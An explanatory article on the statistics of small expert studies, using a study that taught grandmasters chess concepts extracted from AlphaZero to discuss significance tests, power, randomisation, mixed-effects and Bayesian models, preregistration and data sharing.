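Having each grandmaster solve more puzzles, even a thousand, would reduce only E. P²/4 would stay the same because the study would still have only four people. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) illustrate the problem with data on cats and two recipes. They report p = 0.09 from an ordinary test before telling readers that the data came from seven cats.

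Researchers can make the same mistake with test items. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. Averaging over the items and ignoring how they differ can produce far too many false positives. It also makes researchers overestimate how much adding participants helps. If the items are few and varied, the chance of detecting a real effect levels off well below 100%, however many people take part.

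The AlphaZero study had the opposite imbalance, with 103 scored answers from four people. Judd and colleagues' rule of thumb is to enlarge the smaller sample first if both samples vary about equally. Adding two more grandmasters would therefore probably have helped more than giving the first four extra puzzles.

### Were the grandmasters' gains more than luck?

The simplest test treats every answer as independent. The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, a rise of 22.1 points. Overall they solved 37 of 103, or 36%. If nothing had changed between the tests, the standard error of the difference would be

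√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/52 + 1/51)) = 0.095

The rise is 2.3 times this, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true success rate had stayed the same.

If some players or concepts gain more than others, the answers aren't independent, and the p-value should be higher. With P and C at 15 points, it would be about 0.08.

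Another approach is a sign test, which counts each player as one observation. All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to improve or decline, the probability of four improvements would be 1/16, and the probability of four changes in the same direction would be 2/16, or 0.125. This second probability is the two-sided p-value. It is the lowest the test can give with four players, so the study could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test.

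Unlike the sign test, a t-test takes the size of the gains into account, but it assumes that gains follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with four numbers. The players' average gain was 23 points with a standard error of 7, which gives p = 0.045 and a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 45 points.

Researchers can also count concepts. Scores rose on eight and fell on two. Leaving out the three that didn't change, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

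2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024 = 0.11

| One observation is | Result | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 25% correct before, 47% after | 0.02 |
| A player, counting direction only | 4 up, 0 down | 0.125 |
| A player, counting size | Average gain of 23 points | 0.045 |
| A concept, counting direction only | 8 up, 2 down | 0.11 |
| A concept, counting size | Average gain of 0.85 puzzles | 0.02 at best |

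Together, these tests give moderate evidence that the scores rose by more than chance would explain, but no evidence about why they rose. Practice or a new preference for unusual moves would produce the same p-values.

### The reported standard error

The last row of the table differs from the published analysis. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, which would be overwhelming evidence, but the other published figures imply that an ordinary standard error across concepts must be larger than 0.12.

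The total gain was 24 − 13 = 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, and 11/13 is 0.85. Scores fell on two concepts, so those two lost at least one puzzle each. The eight concepts that improved must therefore have gained at least 13 puzzles between them. Gains are whole numbers, so they vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three gained none and two lost one. The squares of these gains add up to

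5 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 25

The variance is then (25 − 11²/13)/12 = 1.31, the standard deviation is 1.14, and the standard error is 1.14/√13 = 0.32. Any other pattern that fits the counts gives a larger standard error.

With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero. A t-test gives p = 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. These are the most favourable values consistent with the counts. The average gain is correct, but the evidence for a gain is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

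### Were some concepts easier to learn?

The grandmaster who studied the 9.Bg5 concept solved none of four puzzles before instruction and two of four afterwards. If nobody learned anything and players had a 36% chance of solving any puzzle, the score on a concept would still rise by two or more puzzles 13% of the time. Among 13 concepts, there would be an 84% chance of at least one such rise. A rise of two puzzles is therefore very little evidence that a player learned a particular concept.

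The scores that fell or stayed level are just as hard to interpret. If every concept were equally learnable, and the lesson raised the chance of solving any puzzle from 25% to 47%, scores would on average rise on 8.1 of the 13 concepts, stay level on 3.0 and fall on 1.9. The actual counts were eight, three and two, so they are no evidence that the experts learned some concepts but not others. Schut and colleagues may be right about why their grandmaster missed 18.a4, but the difference between that concept and the successful one could easily be luck.

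The AlphaZero team gave each player different concepts, which adds to this difficulty. If only one player studies a concept, a low score could reflect the concept, the player or the puzzles, and no later analysis can separate them. However, Judd and colleagues show that giving each person different items usually makes an average effect easier to detect, and giving each player different concepts has a similar advantage.

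### Eight experts and a gain of 15 points

In the eight-expert example, scores on the taught concept rose from 12 to 24 out of 48, while scores on the untaught one rose from 12 to 17. If all the answers are independent, each of these four proportions has a variance of p(1 − p)/48. The variances add up, so the standard error of the net gain is

√((0.188 + 0.250 + 0.188 + 0.229)/48) = 0.133

The net gain is therefore 15 points with a standard error of 13. The 95% confidence interval runs from −12 to 41 points, and p is 0.27. The lesson may have been very effective or may have taught nothing about the concept.

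The same players' raw gain of 25 points includes the effects of everything that raised their scores, not just the instruction. Its standard error is 9.5, which gives p = 0.009, so the evidence would look strong if the untaught concept were left out. Including the untaught concept as a comparison makes the estimate less precise because it adds two more uncertain numbers, but the comparison is still worth having.

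Power is the probability that a study will reach p < 0.05 if an effect of a given size is real. For 80% power, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. To detect a true net gain of 15 points, the team would need

8 × (2.8 × 13.3/14.6)² ≈ 52 experts

With only eight, it would have 80% power only if the true net gain were about 37 points.

These calculations assume independence, and if that assumption is wrong, the true standard error could be smaller or larger. With counterbalancing, the analysis can remove some of the noise by adjusting for each position's difficulty. If success rates vary between positions by 25 points, as assumed earlier, this adjustment lowers the standard error to about 11 points, and the team needs about 37 experts. But if the true net gain varies between players by 20 points, the original standard error of 13 points rises to 15.

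A team can also raise statistical power without recruiting more participants, as Cole, Abitante and colleagues (2025) point out. In a chess study, the most promising way to do this is probably to add the short yes-or-no test described earlier, which collects many more answers per hour.

### Shuffling the assignments

A randomisation test avoids most of these assumptions by relying on how the team assigned concepts to players. For each player, the team subtracts the gain on concept B from the gain on concept A. If the choice of lesson made no difference, a player would have had the same result after either lesson.

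Suppose the eight players' results are:

- Taught A: 3, 1, 1, −1
- Taught B: −2, −1, −1, 1

The averages are 1 and −0.75, a difference of 1.75. Half of this is 0.875 positions per player, the net gain in the example. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight players learn A. The team calculates the difference for all 70 and counts how many are at least as far from zero as 1.75. There are 20, so p is 20/70, or about 0.29. Although six of the eight players improved more on the concept they learned, the result is still quite compatible with luck.

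If eight experts are randomly split into two groups of four, there are 70 possible assignments. The most extreme result is matched only by its mirror image, so the smallest two-sided p-value a permutation test can give is 2/70, or about 0.029. With six experts in two groups of three, there are 20 assignments and the smallest p-value is 0.10. A team should do this calculation before recruiting, because it shows whether the study can reach its significance threshold.

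The figure of 70 also holds only if the order of the test forms doesn't affect the results. In the example, two players in each group took form X first. A stricter test would keep each player's order fixed and allow only the assignments that preserve this balance. That leaves 36 assignments and a smallest possible p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 12 experts, the stricter test has 400 assignments, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.005.

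The test can't correct for a bad answer key or an overlap between the concepts. It also shows only that the lesson affected these players. To apply the result to other players, the team has to argue that they are similar to the ones tested.

### Mixed-effects logistic models

A mixed-effects logistic model uses every answer and keeps track of who gave it and on which position. For the eight-expert study, a simple version is

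log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁(after) + b₂(taught) + b₃(after × taught) + player + position

"After" is 1 in the post-test and 0 in the pre-test, and "taught" is 1 for the concept the player was taught and 0 for the other. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The player term represents how strong each player is, and the position term represents how easy each position is.

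The coefficient b₃ measures the net gain. The players' odds tripled on the taught concept, from 12:36 to 24:24, and rose by a factor of 1.65 on the untaught concept, from 12:36 to 17:31. The ratio of these two factors is 1.8, which is e raised to the power b₃. The ratio's 95% confidence interval, calculated without the player and position terms, runs from 0.5 to 6.3, where 1 means no net gain.

The model treats players and positions as random samples from larger populations, usually with normal distributions. It should also let b₃ vary between players, since some will learn more than others. Otherwise, one fast learner's many correct answers may count as evidence about everybody.

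Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated this kind of problem for ecologists who measure hundreds of plants on two to eight mountains. In some simulations, temperature had no average effect on plant height, but its effect varied between mountains. Analyses that ignored which mountain a plant grew on found a false effect about 20% of the time when this variation was small and about 80% when it was larger, instead of the intended 5%. A chess study has far fewer answers per player than these simulations had plants per mountain, so ignoring which player gave each answer would probably raise its error rate less.

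The model needs enough players to estimate how much they vary. With fewer than five groups, the estimated variation can be zero. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that the model then becomes an ordinary regression that ignores the groups. However, in the simple simulations Gomes (2022) ran for *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, having few groups hardly changed the estimate of the average effect. Oberpriller and colleagues recommend planning for at least eight groups, and switching to a model with a separate fixed term for each group if the estimated variation is zero.

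Eight grandmasters are therefore about the minimum for this method, and four are too few to estimate how much grandmasters differ. Both sets of simulations used linear models. Right-or-wrong answers carry less information than measurements such as plant height, so a chess study may need more grandmasters than the simulations suggest.

Medical researchers sometimes leave out these terms too. Djoumessi and colleagues analysed their six ophthalmologists' answers with a generalised linear model, a class of models that includes logistic regression. The model had terms for the type of help and the stage of the disease, but none for the reader or the photograph, so it treated 1,080 judgements by six people as independent.

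### How radiologists handle readers and cases

Radiology has a well-developed version of the same approach, called the multi-reader, multi-case method. Several readers examine the same cases using two techniques, and the analysis separates variation between readers from variation between cases. One common model treats a reader's accuracy with a technique as the sum of the overall average, the technique's effect, the reader's skill, the reader's response to that technique, and error. It allows the errors to be correlated, because a hard set of cases lowers every reader's accuracy. In a teaching study, the tests before and after instruction take the place of the two techniques.

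The method requires researchers to specify which populations their conclusion covers. Hillis and Schartz (2018) show how much this matters in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*. They start from a study in which five radiologists used two types of MRI to look for tears in the wall of the aorta. They calculate how many cases a similar study would need for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve.

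| Readers | Conclusion applies to | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Other readers and other cases | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | Other readers and other cases | 213 |
| 8 | Other readers and other cases | 134 |
| 5 | Only these readers, but other cases | 126 |
| 5 | Other readers, but only these cases | 166 |

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general. With fewer, they advise limiting the conclusion to the readers in the study. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) relied on this advice when it included four consultants among the 17 readers who examined its 500 cases. Small groups are normal in this field. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

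Radiology studies can use so few readers because each one reads so many cases. A grandmaster who spent ten minutes on each of 213 positions would need about 35 hours for one test, so the method suits medical teaching studies much better than chess studies. Some versions of the method also handle right-or-wrong answers, and *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* recommends iMRMC, a free program that can analyse such studies and calculate the sample size they need.

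A study whose conclusions apply only to its participants can still show that it is possible for top players to learn a machine-extracted concept, because one top player who clearly learned it is enough.

### One expert at a time

Some researchers think psychologists should run studies with few participants more often. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue that researchers can treat each participant as a separate replication of the experiment. They point to vision science, where papers often report only two or three observers and the results hold up well. Normand (2016), in *Less Is More*, argues similarly for single-case designs, in which researchers study individuals intensively.

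Vision scientists can give each observer very many short trials, measure performance precisely, and use tasks in which one trial has little effect on the next. In a chess study, each position takes minutes to solve, answers are scored only as right or wrong, and a lesson is supposed to affect everything that follows. A researcher can also switch a light on and off to see whether perception changes each time, but can't make a grandmaster unlearn a concept to repeat the comparison.

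A team can draw statistical conclusions from a single player by teaching that player several concepts in random order. The player takes a short test on all of them at the start and again after each lesson. If the lessons work, the score on each concept should jump just after its own lesson. Four concepts have 24 possible orders, so if the actual order fits the jumps better than any other, p is 1/24, or 0.042. With five concepts there are 120 orders, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.008.

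This design takes a lot of time. With four concepts and three positions per concept in each test, the player solves 60 positions, which takes ten hours at ten minutes each. A score based on three positions is also very rough, so only a large improvement would stand out. The conclusion applies to only one person, and researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other players to find out how common such learning is.

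To estimate an average effect, adding participants usually helps more than adding trials per participant. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, drew samples from eight large sets of reaction-time data, keeping the total number of trials constant. For most of the 19 effects, testing many participants on a few trials each gave more statistical power than testing a few participants on many trials.

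### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for the effect, called a prior, and updates it using the data. It can directly estimate quantities such as the probability that the net gain is above zero, and it works with any number of participants. But with little data, the result depends heavily on the prior.

In the eight-expert example, if the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the updated estimate is a weighted average of m and the observed 14.6 points, with weights of 1/s² and 1/13.3².

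| Prior for the net gain | Updated estimate | Chance of a net gain before the study | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 0, s = 10 points | 5 points | 50% | 74% |
| Around 0, s = 30 points | 12 points | 50% | 84% |
| Around 15, s = 10 points | 15 points | 93% | 97% |

Someone who expected the lesson to work was almost certain before the study and remains so afterwards. A sceptic's opinion shifts more, but considerable doubt remains. Researchers should report results under several priors, including a sceptical one, so that readers can see how much the data contributed.

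A Bayesian model can also include the player and position terms described above. With few players, its estimate of how much grandmasters differ will not usually be zero, because the prior supplies some variation, but the estimate may come mostly from the prior. Smith and Little also warn that models of this kind pull individual estimates towards the group average, especially when each person provides little data. If one grandmaster learned a concept and three did not, the model may make all four look like slow learners.

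### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose the true net gain is 10 points and a team runs the eight-expert study. With a standard error of 13.3 points, an estimate must be at least 26 points from zero to reach p < 0.05, which happens about 12% of the time. The significant positive estimates average 33 points, more than three times the true gain. If only the significant studies are published, readers will think the lesson works much better than it does.

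*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues from this that small studies rarely add much insight, even when the population is small or testing is expensive. That is too harsh for a study of grandmasters if the team publishes its estimate and interval whatever the result. Six or seven teams could each test eight players and combine their results to reach about the 52 experts calculated above, but only if the unsuccessful studies are published too.

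The same exaggeration can happen within one study. If a team tests 13 concepts and describes the one with the biggest gain, part of that gain will usually be luck. Testing new players on new positions for that concept would give a fairer estimate. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should draw new items as well as new people, because the first result may depend on quirks of the original items. Only people with access to the AlphaZero network can easily find new positions for its concepts.

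### Deciding on the analysis in advance

The grandmasters' results gave p-values from 0.02 to 0.125, depending on what counted as an observation. A researcher could defend any of these analyses, so choosing one after seeing the results makes the p-value hard to interpret. The methods described earlier add more choices, because four ways to score an answer and three ways to measure improvement make 12 combinations. If the 12 tests were independent and the lesson had no effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one gave p < 0.05. The tests overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

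A team can deal with this by putting a dated plan in a public registry before the first expert takes part. Djoumessi and colleagues set their criteria for judging the network before their study began, although they did no formal power calculation. A plan for a teaching study should be specific enough for a stranger to carry out the analysis:

- the concepts, the test positions and the acceptable moves for each, in a file that stays private until testing ends
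- one main score and one main comparison
- the rule for marking reasons, and who will apply it without knowing the phase
- the number of experts, and what happens if one drops out
- the statistical model, and a simpler one to use if it fails to fit
- the smallest net gain that would matter in practice

The plan needs to fix the number of experts before testing starts. A team that tests four grandmasters, looks at the result and recruits two more if p is 0.08 increases its chance of a false positive. If recruitment is unpredictable, the plan can set a closing date instead.

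The team should also write its analysis code and run it on invented data while there is still time to change the design. This often shows that the planned model can't estimate what the team wants to know. The team can still run unplanned analyses, as long as the paper labels them as exploratory.

### What to publish when players are identifiable

Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers, which also prevents readers from recalculating the standard error. Readers could have done so from a list of the 13 pairs of scores, one before and one after instruction for each concept. Without player labels, the list would have revealed little beyond the existing table.

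A team should generally publish the smallest set of numbers that lets others repeat the main analysis. For the randomisation test in the eight-expert example, that means eight numbers, one per player, each labelled with the concept that player learned. The team can sort the numbers within each group so that their order doesn't help identify players. It can also publish how many players solved each position before and after the lesson. These totals don't reveal any individual's result unless everyone or nobody solved the position.

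The full table of answers is more sensitive. A table showing only whether each answer was right is safer than one listing the moves, which can reveal a player's style. Written comments are riskier than moves, so players should approve any quotation before it is published. If even a table of right and wrong answers would identify someone, an independent statistician can check the analysis under a confidentiality agreement, and the team can release its code with simulated data in the same format.

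Consent forms should cover these data as well as names and scores. Players who agreed only to the publication of averages may later refuse to share more, and the researchers would be unable to answer reasonable questions about their results.
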